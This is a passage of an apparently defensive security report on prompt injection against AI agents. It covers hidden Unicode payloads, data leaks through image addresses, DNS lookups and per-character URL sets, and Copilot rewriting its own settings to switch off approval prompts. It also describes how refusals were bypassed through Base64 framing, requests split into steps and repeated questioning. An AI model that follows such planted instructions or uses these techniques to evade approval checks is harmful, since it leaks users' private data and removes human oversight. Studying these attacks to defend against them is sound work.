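The code tool made such a difference because a model with Python can decode the characters in a line or two of code. But most of these runs included hints in the system prompt, which the attacker in this report's threat model cannot edit. Without hints, the success rate was at most 1.1% with no tool and 0 to 11% with one.

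Graves suggests that OpenAI's models may fail on tag characters because of how their tokenizer works. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI deletes these characters, as Rehberger reported in 2025. GPT-5.2 could decode zero-width digits, reaching about 70% with hints and the tool, so it could evidently solve this sort of puzzle.

Aiersilan and colleagues got much higher rates. By the end of July 2026, they had given each model four homework assignments, three times each. A hidden request told the model to open its reply with a reminder about honest work and end it with a set phrase. They rate Claude versions 3 to 4, Gemini, Grok 4 Fast and Qwen3 as printing the phrase every time, DeepSeek V3 and Mistral's Codestral as printing it in fewer than half the trials, and GPT-5 as never printing it. These ratings are based partly on vendor statements and security reports, not only on the trials.

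The wording of the hidden request may explain much of the gap. In Graves's test, a model had to get the user's question wrong to obey. The homework request only added something to a normal answer, so a model could satisfy both the teacher and the student. A real attacker would presumably prefer the second kind of request. Both tests put the hidden text in the user's message rather than in a web page or a tool result, so neither gives a success rate for indirect injection.

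On 5 August 2026, Aiersilan and colleagues tested newer models. Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash each followed the hidden instructions in all six trials. When a visible request said to add no reminders or closing lines, Gemini 3.6 Flash stopped following them, but Grok still did in five of six trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro in all six. Telling the models to ignore any instructions in the pasted material worked much better. The attack then succeeded in only two of 17 trials, though nobody had revised the hidden text to overcome that warning. In the ChatGPT app, GPT-5.6 Sol showed no sign of having received the hidden text. Claude Opus 5 read it, did not act on it, and told the user what instructions it contained.

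### Hidden text in an agent's output

Models can write tag characters as well as read them, so an attacker can use the same trick to get data out. In the payload, the attacker tells the agent to find something private, such as a confirmation code, and add it in invisible characters to the end of a link. The link looks ordinary, and when the user clicks it, the hidden characters go to the attacker's server as part of the address. Graves cites Rehberger's 2024 demonstration of such a leak from Microsoft Copilot. A user can also spread hidden data by copying an agent's reply into a public page.

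A model that can run code can also use the more awkward encodings. Rehberger got ChatGPT 4.5 to write text in Sneaky Bits when it could run code, but had mixed success without tools. Embrace The Red's *ASCII Smuggler Tool* therefore recommends filtering tag characters from a model's replies as well as its input.

### Four coding agents

In August 2025, during his Month of AI Bugs, Rehberger published invisible-injection findings on four coding agents. For Google's Jules, he wrote a GitHub issue with a visible request for a harmless code comment and hidden instructions to add another function and to compile and run the program. Jules approved its own plan and carried out all of these requests. Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection* notes that the hidden request was visible in the plan to a user who expanded the individual steps.

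The demonstration against Sourcegraph's Amp made the agent find an API key and put it in a web address. Embrace The Red's *Amp Code* describes how a short visible phrase just before the hidden text made the attack more reliable. Such a phrase also helped the attack against Amazon Q Developer, which runs on Claude models, but the attack was still less reliable than one in ordinary text, according to Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection*.

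Windsurf followed instructions hidden in a file that looked empty and called its web tool. Embrace The Red's *Sneaking Invisible Instructions by Developers in Windsurf* mentions that the editor's tiny preview pane displayed the hidden text, an exception to Rashidi's claim that no mainstream editor shows tag characters.

| Agent | When Rehberger reported it | Vendor's response | Last known status |
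|---|---|---|---|
| Google Jules | 26 May 2025; the model's behaviour in February 2024 | Google accepted the 2024 report as a valid bug | No fix by 15 August 2025 |
| Amp | 14 June 2025 | Sourcegraph began removing the characters | Fixed |
| Amazon Q Developer | 5 July 2025 | AWS resolved it without a public advisory | Fixed by 8 August 2025 |
| Windsurf | 30 May 2025 | Windsurf acknowledged the report, then stopped replying until publication | Fix promised but not confirmed |

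The problem in Jules came from the Gemini models, and Google did not fix it. According to BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*, when the security company FireTail reported the same behaviour, Google replied that it could lead only to social engineering. That is hard to reconcile with an agent having compiled and run a stranger's code. In December 2025, Rehberger's *Agentic ProbLLMs* still listed the behaviour as unaddressed and showed hidden text getting Google's newer coding agent, Antigravity, to run commands. The August 2026 trials by Aiersilan and colleagues suggest that Gemini had not changed, though they did not test Jules.

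Anthropic's position seems to have shifted. In 2025, as far as Rehberger knew, the company had no plans to stop Claude from following instructions written in tag characters. In February 2026 he hid an instruction in a copy of one of OpenAI's published skills. With automatic approval of shell commands turned on, Claude Code downloaded and ran a script from his server. When he tried again on 10 February, Claude Code detected the characters and refused every time, though he could not tell whether the change was deliberate. Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills* reports that the claude.ai website had no such protection.

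### Can developers just strip the characters?

Stripping tag characters works well and takes little effort, but it has to happen before the text reaches the model and cover every entry channel. A filter on the user's typed message would not have protected Jules, which copied its hidden text from a GitHub issue. A model provider that strips the characters in its API, the interface other companies' software uses to reach the model, protects every agent built on that model, while filtering only the provider's own chat app leaves those agents exposed. Developers should also strip the characters before anyone or anything checks the text, so that the user, the keyword filter and the model all work from the same version. Rashidi instead suggests showing a visible placeholder for each invisible character, so that the user at least knows something is there.

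A Java filter that deletes tag characters in a single pass can leave some behind. Java stores each tag character as two halves, called surrogates. AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* describes an input in which one complete pair sits between the two halves of another. When the filter deletes the inner pair, the outer halves join to form a new tag character, which the filter misses. AWS's solution is to repeat the filtering until the text stops changing and to delete any unpaired surrogates.

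Stripping also breaks a few legitimate emoji. The flag of England is a black flag emoji followed by invisible tags for the letters "gbeng" and an end marker, and without them the model receives a plain black flag. The flags of Scotland and Wales break in the same way. A coding agent probably doesn't need these flags, but a developer who wants to keep them could allow those exact sequences and delete all other tags.

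The other encodings are harder to filter because their characters are common in ordinary text. Several Indic scripts need zero-width joiners to form letters correctly, and many emoji use them to combine smaller ones. Variation selectors are common in emoji, and Arabic or Hebrew text may contain direction marks. A filter that deleted all of these would damage text in languages that hundreds of millions of people use. Graves recommends looking for the patterns that encodings produce, such as long runs of two alternating characters, rather than banning whole categories of characters.

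Pattern rules can also miss payloads. Rehberger's scanner raises a serious alert for a run of more than ten tag characters, or for more than 100 scattered through a file. The English flag emoji doesn't trigger this alert because it has only six. A payload of 90 tag characters split into short pieces wouldn't trigger it either, and could still work if the model put the pieces back together. When Rehberger ran the scanner on two public collections of skills, it found mostly emoji and a few test files for other security scanners, and nothing that looked like an attack.

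Even a perfect filter would leave the agent open to a payload in plain English.

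## How does private data leave through an agent?

An attacker who gets an agent to follow a planted instruction still needs an exit channel, a route that carries the data somewhere the attacker can read it. Vendors tend to respond to a leak by closing the channel it used, so several of the cases below describe a fix and then a way around it.

The most obvious harm is deliberate exfiltration, in which the payload makes the agent send private data to a server or account that the attacker controls. An agent can also post private data where anyone can read it, such as in a comment on a public pull request, as happened in Guan's Comment and Control attacks. It could also expose data by accident, for example by pasting a log that contains a password into a public bug report.

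An agent can also disclose its own system prompt or tool definitions. These may reveal nothing about the user, but they help an attacker choose which tools to target.

### Images that load by themselves

Chatbots usually format their replies in Markdown, which uses plain-text marks for headings, links and images. The mark for an image contains a web address, and the client (the app or browser tab that displays the conversation) requests the picture from that address without asking the user.

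A web address can also carry data, just as the address of a search page contains the search term. In the payload, the attacker tells the agent to find something private and write an image tag whose address ends with it. The client requests the image, and the attacker's server logs the whole address, even if it has no image to return.

*ChatGPT Plugins* describes how a malicious website used this leak to take the conversation history from an early version of ChatGPT that could call outside services. The same leak has since appeared in many products. The security company PromptArmor demonstrated it in Hugging Face Chat. In the demonstration, a user uploads a confidential financial document and then adds a website of customer reviews to the same conversation. Hidden text on the website makes the model put the financial data into an image address. Embrace The Red's *OpenHands and the Lethal Trifecta*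 shows a coding agent losing a GitHub access token in the same way.

A developer who blocks outside images in chat replies also has to block them in everything else the client can display. Cursor can display Mermaid diagrams, which a model writes as a few lines of text describing boxes and arrows. Rehberger found that a box could contain an image from any address. Embrace The Red's *Cursor IDE* demonstrates an attack in which the user asks Cursor to explain a short program with a payload in its comments. Cursor gathers its stored memories about the user, puts them in the address of an image inside a diagram, and displays the diagram. A second version searches the project for API keys. The diagram appears only when it is finished, so the user can't notice a long, odd address while the model is writing it.

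Rehberger reported the flaw, listed as CVE-2025-54132 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, on 30 June 2025. Cursor released a fix in version 1.3 on 29 July. In October the vulnerability database GCVE (2025) listed a second entry, CVE-2025-61589, covering other ways to load an image from a diagram that the first fix had missed. Cursor blocked those in version 1.7.

### DNS lookups

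A computer looks up a name such as mail.example.com in DNS before connecting to it. The lookup normally reaches a server chosen by the owner of example.com, who can log the lookup. An attacker who owns a domain can therefore receive data placed in the part of the name before the domain. The lookup delivers the data even if the connection then fails.

Claude Code asks the user before it runs most shell commands, but in early 2025 it had a list of commands that it ran without asking. Rehberger found the list in the product's code and asked Claude to look for a weakness in it. Claude picked out ping, nslookup, host and dig, four network diagnostic commands that look up domain names. In the resulting attack, described in Embrace The Red's *Claude Code*, instructions in a source file made the agent copy an API key from the project's settings and ping a domain name that began with the key, without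 asking the user for approval.

The model refused when Rehberger asked directly for the settings file, and when the lookup went to a domain well known from security testing. It complied once he obscured the file's name and used his own domain. Anthropic rated the flaw, CVE-2025-55284, 7.1 out of 10 and fixed it on 6 June 2025, 11 days after the report. Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up* lists a DNS leak in Amazon Q Developer from the same month of disclosures.

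DNS can also get data out of a sandbox that blocks web traffic. Zenity Labs' *It's Always DNS in Claude's Sandbox* describes a Google Drive document disguised as a company policy on using Claude. The document included a "mandatory" test to confirm that the sandbox where Claude runs code could not reach the outside world. When the user asked for a summary of the document, Claude saved an earlier chat message to a file and tried to connect to an address that began with the file's contents. The sandbox blocked the connection, but the DNS lookup containing the message had already been sent.

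Zenity Labs reported this channel on 28 November 2025 and confirmed on 12 December that Anthropic had closed it. A later deployment reopened it. In May 2026 the same researcher used it in both directions, sending commands into the sandbox in DNS answers and getting their output back in DNS lookups. Anthropic marked the new report as a duplicate because someone else had already reported that the channel was open again. Zenity Labs gives no date for a second fix.

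### Browsers, shells and public ports

Any tool that opens web pages can send data out, since the agent can put the data in the address. A shell can do the same with an ordinary download command. *How Devin AI Can Leak Your Secrets via Multiple Means*, a post by Rehberger on Embrace The Red, describes how Devin, Cognition's coding agent, could leak secrets through its browser, its shell and images in its chat window. Rehberger published the details more than 120 days after notifying Cognition.

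Devin could also publish data without sending it to anyone in particular. Embrace The Red's *AI Kill Chain in Action* describes Devin's expose_port tool, which gives a program on Devin's machine a public web address so that the user can test a website under construction. A payload can make Devin use the tool to expose private files or services without human approval.

In *The Summer of Johann*, Willison (2025) noticed that vendors had left an alarming number of Rehberger's reports unfixed after 90 or 120 days. In most of these cases, a fix would have made the product much less useful. For example, a coding agent needs to read documentation and download packages, and both involve requests to outside servers.

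### Approved domains with space to rent

Developers often compromise by letting the agent contact only approved domains. Embrace The Red's *AI Domination* gives three conditions for leaking data through such a list. The attacker needs an approved site, a way to send data to it in an ordinary page request, and a way to see what arrived. A company's own website usually fails the last condition because only the company can read its logs. Cloud services meet that condition because they rent out space under their own domain names and let customers see the traffic to their own space.

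The list of domains from which ChatGPT could load images included one that Microsoft's Azure cloud uses for customer storage. Rehberger opened a storage account there and turned on logging. In Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*, a payload makes ChatGPT display an image from that account and include notes on the user's recent conversations in the image's address, which Rehberger then reads in his log. OpenAI's coding agent Codex had a similar problem. Willison explains that its suggested list of approved domains included one where anybody could rent an Azure server.

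The email app Superhuman allowed images from docs.google.com. That domain also hosts Google Forms, which save any answers included in the address used to open them. An attacker could therefore create a form and wait for the agent to fill it in by putting private data in an image address. Willison noted in January 2026 that Superhuman had treated the report as urgent and fixed the flaw.

In a case from June 2026, an attacker could receive data without access to server logs. Claude Code could fetch any page on huggingface.co, a site where people share AI models, without asking the user. Anyone can create a repository there, but only Hugging Face can see the requests. According to *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), published by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, the attacker could use the site's download counts instead. A payload makes the agent fetch particular files from the attacker's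 repositories, and the attacker works out the message from which counts went up. The flaw affected Claude Code from version 0.2.54 until 2.1.163. The method would be slow, and other visitors' downloads would add noise to the counts, so it would suit a short access token better than a document.

An approved site can also redirect a request to an unapproved one. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Bugs Put Private Data at Risk* reports that researchers at the security company Tenable got past ChatGPT's address check with Bing tracking links, which redirect from a trusted domain to other sites.

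### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

In 2025 the security company Radware found a leak in ChatGPT, OpenAI fixed it, and Radware then found a way around the fix. The first attack targeted Deep Research, a mode in which ChatGPT spends several minutes gathering material for a report and can read the user's Gmail.

The attacker sends the user an email about a staff restructuring, with instructions that can be invisible on screen. Later the user asks for a report on the day's emails. ChatGPT reads the attacker's email and a real one from the personnel department. It takes an employee's name and address from the real email and opens a web page with those details in the URL. The request comes from OpenAI's servers, so the user's employer can't see it on its own network, and nothing appears on the user's screen.

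Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes the series of attempts this took. ChatGPT refused a plain request to send the details out, and refused again when the email claimed that the user had asked for this. The researchers then asked the agent what tools it had and learned the name of the one that opens web pages. Naming that tool in the email worked some of the time, and adding an instruction to retry after failures helped, but ChatGPT still often left out the personal details. It included them when the email asked for them in Base64, a standard way of rewriting data as letters and digits, and presented this as a security measure. Base64 offers no secrecy, because anyone can reverse it. Radware reports a 100% success rate in repeated tests of the final version but doesn't say how many tests it ran.

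Radware reported ShadowLeak on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. After the fix, ChatGPT would open a web address only exactly as it had received it. This prevented the agent from adding data to an address, which every leak through web addresses described so far had relied on, except the one using download counts.

On 26 September Radware reported ZombieAgent, which needed no such step. The attacker's email contains a set of complete web addresses, one for each letter, one for each digit and one for a space. ChatGPT spells out the stolen text by opening the address for each character in order. To send "tea", it opens the addresses for "t", "e" and "a" without changing them, and the attacker reads the word in the server's log.

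Each request reveals one of 37 symbols (26 letters, 10 digits and the space), which conveys log₂ 37, or about 5.2 bits. A 20-character secret takes 20 requests and conveys about 104 bits. The set has no capital letters, so it would garble a case-sensitive API key, but adding 26 more addresses fixes that and still takes only one request per character. An attacker could also prepare an address for every pair of symbols, which takes 37 × 37 = 1,369 addresses and halves the requests for a 20-character secret to 10.

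Requests can arrive out of order, which would scramble the secret. Radware's *ZombieAgent* avoids this by using a separate address for each symbol in each position, so an "e" in second place has a different address from an "e" in fifth place. A 20-character secret then requires a set of 740 addresses, though ChatGPT opens only 20 of them.

ZombieAgent could also persist across conversations. OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from saving memories in a chat that used Gmail or another connected service, but ChatGPT could still read its memories and then use the service. A shared file could therefore plant a memory that made ChatGPT check for an email from the attacker and follow its instructions every time the user typed a message.

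OpenAI fixed ZombieAgent on 16 December 2025, and Radware published it on 8 January 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*. *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* explains that ChatGPT now opens a link from an email only if the link appears in a well-known public index or the user typed it into the chat. This rule stops ChatGPT from opening addresses that an attacker has just created.

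An attacker might get around a check that only allows URLs in a search index by using pages that are already indexed. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* points out that anyone with a fairly large website probably has 36 such pages, one for each letter and digit. The payload then only has to tell the model which page stands for which character. Rehberger described this trick in 2023, and OpenAI's paper acknowledges that it remains possible. The fix makes it harder to steal data in bulk, but an attacker could still extract a password.

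### Reprompt and orders that arrive later

In each of these attacks, someone who found the payload could see what it was meant to steal. In January 2026, the security company Varonis published an attack on Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer chatbot, in which the payload didn't reveal this.

The attack starts with a link to Microsoft's real Copilot site. Text at the end of the link fills in the chat box, and Copilot runs it as though the user had typed it. The attacker writes the user's first request, which this report's threat model otherwise rules out. The user only has to click once, and the exchange continues even if they close the tab.

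Varonis' *Reprompt* describes how a prompt got Copilot to send out private data in web addresses despite two safeguards. Copilot needed a reason to open an address, so the prompt posed a puzzle about identifying a bird, whose picture was at an address containing the user's name. Copilot also removed private data from addresses before opening them, but only on the first request, so the researchers told it to do everything twice and compare the results. In a test with a made-up secret phrase, Copilot deleted the phrase the first time and sent it the second time.

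The attacker's server answered each request with the next instruction. It requested the user's local time, then their location, then everything Copilot had learned about them, then a summary of their last conversation. The server could also base a request on the previous answer, for example by requesting more sensitive details after receiving the victim's industry. Anyone who inspected the original link would find a request for a user name and an instruction to follow the server's replies.

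Microsoft had patched the flaw by the time Varonis published it, and the business version, Microsoft 365 Copilot, was not affected. In June 2026 Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, a similar attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. The Next Web reports that one click on a microsoft.com link could have exposed emails, calendar entries and files. According to TechRadar, the data left through Bing, which the Copilot page trusted and which could forward the request. Microsoft has patched this flaw too.

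### What an agent discloses about itself

Rehberger began his attack on Claude Code by getting it to print its system prompt, which he calls his usual first step. From the prompt, he learned which tools the agent had and which of them needed approval. He found Devin's expose_port tool the same way. Xie, Luo and colleagues (2025) turn this into a procedure in *Exploit Tool Invocation Prompt for Tool Behavior Hijacking in LLM-Based Agentic System*. They extract the prompt, look through the tool definitions for a weak point, and write a payload for it.

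Their example from the coding agent Cline shows what an attacker might look for. Cline's tool for running commands has a setting called requires_approval. When the user has turned on automatic approval, the model sets it to true for commands that could do damage and false for ones it classifies as safe. An attacker who has read the tool's definition knows that this value determines whether the user sees the command, and can write a payload that tries to influence it.

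In Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), researchers used Copilot to send the text of private emails to an outside server after one click. The attack combined Copilot's access to a connected Gmail account with an undocumented setting in the web address that made a prompt run as soon as the page loaded. The researchers found the setting by questioning Copilot. Its first answer was that running a prompt on page load was impossible, and it explained why. They kept asking after each refusal until an answer named the setting and the protections that had supposedly disabled it, and they found that the setting still worked. A model may invent details about its own software, but an attacker can easily test them. Varonis told Microsoft in December 2025, and Microsoft shipped patches on 18 August 2026.

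Keeping this information secret would probably not stop a determined attacker, who can question their own copy of a product for as long as they like. The list of approved commands in Claude Code, for example, was in a file that every user had downloaded. Disclosure does more direct harm when a system prompt contains information about the user. ChatGPT's system prompt included the notes on recent conversations that Rehberger sent to his Azure account.

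### Is theft easier to induce than direct harm?

Getting an agent to leak data might be easier than getting it to take a harmful action, since agents routinely read files and open web pages, while deleting records or transferring money is more likely to look wrong. *IterInject* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence. The researchers attacked four models on a benchmark with 120 cases in which the attacker wants a harmful action and 128 in which the attacker wants data. They used two automated methods, an earlier one called AgentVigil and their own, IterInject. After each failure, IterInject labels what went wrong, and a second language model rewrites the payload using the record of earlier attempts.

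The table gives the percentage of cases in which the attacker achieved their goal. Each case counts as one try, even though the methods could revise the payload several times. Theft counts only if the agent both found the data and sent it.

| Model | AgentVigil, harmful action | AgentVigil, theft | IterInject, harmful action | IterInject, theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 14.2% | 21.9% | 44.2% | 22.7% |
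| MiniMax-M2.7 | 28.3% | 60.2% | 45.0% | 44.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.2% | 93.8% | 90.8% | 89.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 48.3% | 58.6% | 69.2% | 60.2% |

With AgentVigil, theft succeeded more often than harmful action on all four models. With IterInject, harmful action succeeded more often on all four, though by no more than one percentage point on two of them. Success seems to depend on the attack method at least as much as on the type of harm. Chen and colleagues suggest that AgentVigil does better at some thefts because it varies its payloads more, which may help with two-stage attacks.

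Only one of the four models often failed to send data it had found. Under IterInject, MiniMax-M2.7 found the data in 75% of the theft cases but sent it in 44.5%. For the other three, the rate of sending the data was 2 to 10 percentage points lower than the rate of finding it, so an agent that had collected the data usually sent it as well.

A smaller test on Claude Code seems to give more support to the idea that theft is easier. IterInject succeeded on all three targets that involved disclosing information, two of three that involved running something once, and none of three that involved a lasting change to files. But there were only nine targets, and Chen and colleagues recorded the best result for each. They also ran Claude Code with MiniMax-M2.1 instead of Anthropic's own model and approved every permission request automatically. The three disclosure targets were repeating a phrase,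 reading a sensitive file and revealing environment variables. Making a network request was a separate target, so the test doesn't show how often a complete theft would work.

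## Why do weaknesses that can each be patched add up to a larger risk?

Vendors closed most of the leaks described in the last section, some within two weeks, but researchers kept finding new ones, often in the same products. An attacker needs only one complete attack path, meaning a route from an entry channel to some harm, and a patch usually removes only a few paths. The number of bugs a vendor has fixed is therefore a poor guide to how exposed its agent still is.

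### The Month of AI Bugs

In August 2025, Rehberger published 29 blog posts under the title Month of AI Bugs. Of the posts listed on Embrace The Red, 27 cover 15 named products, mostly coding agents. Windsurf got four posts, and Amp, Devin, Jules and Amazon Q Developer got three each. In a conference paper from February 2026, Rehberger puts the total at over two dozen previously unknown vulnerabilities.

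Rehberger usually worked as he had with Claude Code, searching the system prompt for a tool that could do harm without the developer's approval and then writing a payload for it. He spent $500 on testing Devin alone. Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025), which announced the series, reports that every coding agent he reviewed had vulnerabilities. But he chose the products himself and mostly published the attacks that worked, without counting the ones that failed. The series is good evidence that these flaws existed, but not of how likely an attack is to succeed.

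The same few weaknesses appeared in products from several companies. Windsurf, Devin, OpenHands, Amp and Jules could all leak data through images. Claude Code and Amazon Q Developer both allowed DNS lookups without approval. Copilot, Amp and Amazon's Kiro could all rewrite their own configuration. Payloads could also be reused. The web page that had hijacked Claude Computer Use in 2024 also worked on OpenHands, and according to Embrace The Red, Rehberger changed only the program to be downloaded. In his paper, he blames design failures that the products shared, namely treating the model's output as a security control, weak sandboxing and missing human approval.

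Vendors differed much more in how they responded. The table gives the cases with the clearest dates, all from 2025.

| Product | Weakness | Reported | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | DNS lookups without approval | 26 May | Fixed 6 June |
| Cursor | Images inside diagrams | 30 June | Resolved 7 July, released 29 July |
| Amazon Q Developer | An approved file-search command could start other programs | 5 July | Fixed 17 July; advisory on 7 October |
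| GitHub Copilot | The agent could switch off its own approval requests | 29 June | Fixed 12 August; bypassed later |
| Windsurf | A web tool and images could both leak data | 30 May | Questions about a fix unanswered after almost three months |
| Devin | Several exit channels, including public ports | 6 April | Questions about a fix unanswered after 120 days |
| OpenHands | The agent downloaded and ran a stranger's program | 13 March | No fix reported after more than 140 days |

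Attackers could get the same data out of Windsurf in two ways. Its tool for reading web pages ran without approval, and its chat window loaded images from any address, so a patch for either one would have left the other open. Embrace The Red's *Hijacking Windsurf* withholds the payloads because neither flaw had a fix. According to Embrace The Red's *Windsurf*, the product also saved memories without the user's approval, so an attacker could plant an instruction once and use either route in later sessions.

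Other researchers soon found problems in the same product. HiddenLayer (2025), a security company, reported on 1 August that a README could make Windsurf send a secret from the project to an outside server, even with automatic execution turned off. It had received no response by 17 October. Tenable (2025) suggested in September that Windsurf require approval for the web tool, and its published timeline ends on 9 October with another request for an update. Adversa AI's *Windsurf Agent Security Risks*, a security rating, still listed the image leak and the memory problem in August 2026.

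### How Copilot came to approve its own commands

GitHub Copilot's agent runs inside VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. In mid-2025 it asked the developer before running a terminal command, but it wrote files in the project folder without asking and saved each change to disk immediately instead of holding it for review.

One file in that folder can hold the editor's settings for the project. Rehberger found an experimental setting in the ordinary version of VS Code that turned off every approval request, and Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* describes how he used it. When a developer asks Copilot about a source file that contains a payload, Copilot follows the payload and adds one line to the settings file. The editor applies the new setting immediately, and Copilot then runs the attacker's chosen command without asking for approval. In the basic demonstration the command opened the calculator,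 and in another it downloaded malware that connected the computer to Rehberger's server.

A reviewer who looked at these steps one at a time might not have reported any of them. Models are known to follow stray instructions in source files, and nobody can fully fix this. Coding agents are supposed to write files. The setting existed for developers who wanted fewer interruptions and accepted the risk, and running commands is reasonably safe while a person approves each one. But the approval request was the only safeguard that kept a stranger's text from triggering terminal commands, and the agent had permission to edit the file that controlled those requests.

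Rehberger calls the general pattern the AI Kill Chain, in which prompt injection is followed by a confused deputy and then by automatic tool invocation. In this case, the injection is the text in the source file, and Copilot is the confused deputy because it uses the developer's permission to edit the project to act for the attacker. Automatic invocation happens twice, first for the file edit that needed no approval and then for the commands that no longer needed it. Willison stresses automatic invocation because many products rely on a human to confirm each action, and an attack that rewrites the configuration removes that check.

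Microsoft was already tracking the flaw when Rehberger reported it, and two other researchers, Markus Vervier and Ari Marzouk, had also found it. Microsoft released a fix for the flaw, CVE-2025-53773, on 12 August. Rehberger had told Microsoft that other files posed the same danger, including one that defines tasks for the editor to run and one that lists MCP servers.

Marzouk wrote in a post from 27 November, collected in Intruder's *CVE-2025-53773*, that he had bypassed the fix and that Microsoft had since patched the bypass as CVE-2025-64660. The later flaw used workspace files, which can override the settings of the projects they contain (The Hacker News, 2025). Cursor and another coding agent, Roo Code, had the same problem.

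### AgentHopper

For a few weeks in the summer of 2025, several popular agents had unpatched flaws at the same time that let an attacker run commands. Rehberger wondered whether a single payload could exploit them all and spread from one agent to the next, as viruses once spread on floppy disks. He built a demonstration called AgentHopper, using Google's Gemini CLI to write most of the code, and published it that summer.

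The AgentHopper attack starts with a payload in a repository. When a developer's agent reads the payload, the agent downloads and runs a program that adds the payload to other repositories on the same computer and uploads the changed versions to GitHub. A colleague who downloads one of these and opens it with a different agent is also infected, because the payload contains separate instructions for each product and each agent follows its own. Embrace The Red's *AgentHopper* lists Copilot, Amp, Amazon Q Developer and Kiro as targets. These products had different flaws, but in all four the result was that the agent ran a program.

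A vendor reading only its own bug report would have seen a flaw that could compromise one developer at a time. The official record of the Copilot flaw, MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025), includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which rated the technical impact as total but marked the flaw as not automatable. That assessment is fair for a single flaw that requires somebody to open a file, but AgentHopper automated nearly every other step, using bugs in other companies' products. If Microsoft alone had patched, the payload could still have spread among users of the other three agents.

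Rehberger ran AgentHopper only on his own repositories, with a safety switch that asked for approval before each infection, so nobody knows how fast it would have spread. All four vendors had patched their flaws before he published. AgentHopper also depended on ordinary carelessness, because it could upload its changes only if the developer's keys worked without a passphrase and the repository accepted changes pushed straight over the existing code. A passphrase would have stopped it from spreading through any of the four agents, or through a fifth with an undiscovered bug, though the first developer's computer would still have been compromised.

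### When any one weakness is enough

Rehberger's slides list five ways for data to leave Devin: images in the chat window, the shell, the browser, connected services and the tool that opens public ports. Suppose an agent with these five exits also has six entry channels, say web pages, issues, README files, emails, tool descriptions and stored memory. If text from any entry can reach any exit, an attacker has 6 × 5 = 30 possible paths for stealing data. Closing one exit removes six of these paths and leaves 24.

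A real agent would probably have fewer than 30 working paths, because some combinations won't work, and some paths will be easier to use than others. If most attackers rely on images to get data out, blocking images should stop more than a fifth of attacks, at least at first. But an attacker who can practise on the product will look for another exit, and may find 24 open paths nearly as useful as 30. Against that attacker, most of the benefit of blocking exits comes when the last one is closed.

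Counting paths gives no probabilities, so take a second example. An agent has 20 weaknesses, any one of which is enough for a breach, and over some period an attacker has a 2% chance of succeeding through each. Engineers describe such weaknesses as being in parallel. The attacker fails at any one of them with probability 0.98. If the weaknesses are independent, the attacker fails at all 20 with probability 0.98²⁰, which is about 0.67. The chance that at least one works is what remains:

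1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

Here p is the chance for each weakness and n is the number of weaknesses. Patching one weakness lowers n to 19, and the result is still about 32%.

| Change to the agent | Chance that at least one weakness works |
|---|---|
| None | 33.2% |
| Patch one weakness | 31.9% |
| Patch ten weaknesses | 18.3% |
| Halve the chance for all 20 | 18.2% |
| Patch 19 weaknesses | 2.0% |

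A measure that makes every weakness half as likely to work reduces the total risk about as much as ten patches, even though it doesn't fully close any of them. The example also assumes that all 20 weaknesses are equally likely to work. If one had a 20% chance instead of 2%, the total would be about 46%. Patching that one would bring the total down to 32%, while patching one of the others would bring it down only to 44%. A vendor that knows which bugs are worst and fixes them first can do a lot better than the table suggests.

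Nobody has measured these probabilities for a real agent. The weaknesses in one product probably aren't independent, because they share a model and a good deal of software, and this complicates any numerical estimate of total exposure.

### When every step has to work

The steps in the Copilot attack are in series, so the attacker needs all of them to succeed and their probabilities multiply. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Copilot follows the payload 30% of the time, then edits the settings file 90% of the time, and then runs the command 90% of the time. The whole attack would succeed about 24% of the time (0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9).

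Training the model to follow half as many payloads would cut the attack's success rate to 12%. Suppose instead that the editor asks the developer before changing any settings, and that only 5% of attempted edits get through. The attack then succeeds about 1.4% of the time (0.3 × 0.05 × 0.9). This check works whether the payload arrived in a source file, a web page or a GitHub issue, because all of those attacks need the same edit.

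A single block can also remove many of the paths counted earlier. Embrace The Red recommends restricting Devin's internet access by default and blocking images from untrusted domains. The first measure would cover both the shell and the browser. Images need their own block because they load in the user's chat window, not on Devin's machine. If both measures worked, at most two of the five exits would remain, and the 30 paths would fall to 12 or fewer. Attack trees, covered later, can map such combinations for a real system.

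Splitting an attack into more steps can make it more likely to succeed, even though each extra step multiplies the total probability by a number no greater than one. When Rehberger put his whole request to Devin on one web page, Devin often refused. He then split it over two pages. The first told Devin to start a local web server containing the user's files and go to the second page for more instructions. The second told it to open that server to the internet and leak the address. According to Embrace The Red, this made the malicious parts less obvious, and Devin carried them out without objecting. An attacker whose single blunt request works 10% of the time would do far better with two steps that the agent accepts 95% of the time each, which succeed together about 90% of the time.

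Chaining weaknesses can also make the damage worse without making the attack more likely. In 2026 Rehberger combined a data leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot with a way to write to its memory. According to a summary on daily.dev, a single compromise could then create a back door that stole data from any later conversation. The leak alone would have exposed far less. Microsoft patched the flaws in early 2026.

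Multiplication helps the defender only if the attacker can't replace the blocked step. Oasis Security describes an attack chain against Claude that began with a redirect on claude.com. The redirect let an attacker place a convincing result in Google Search, which took the victim to a chat with hidden instructions already filled in. Claude then uploaded private data to the attacker's account. Fixing the redirect would spoil the search result, but the attacker could presumably email the victim a link to the chat instead. Blocking the upload would be harder to get around.

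The same problem affects more elaborate models of an attack. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, divide attacks on language model applications into seven stages:

- initial access, which is the prompt injection
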